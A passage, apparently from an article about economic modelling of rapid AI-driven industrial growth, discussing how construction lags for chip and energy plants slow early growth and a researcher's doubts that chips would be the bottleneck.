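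But someone has to start those extra plants three years before the economy needs the chips. In a sudden rush, nobody has started them, and higher prices can't produce the missing plants. Lags therefore slow growth most at the start. In the transition model in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a one-year lag in all industries lengthens the first doubling of energy output from 2.4 years to 5.6, even with full reinvestment.

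That model can't show whether chips would cause a longer delay than energy, because its 71 industries are too broad to track advanced chip plants separately. Binder told the commenters that he doubted chips would be the bottleneck. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.
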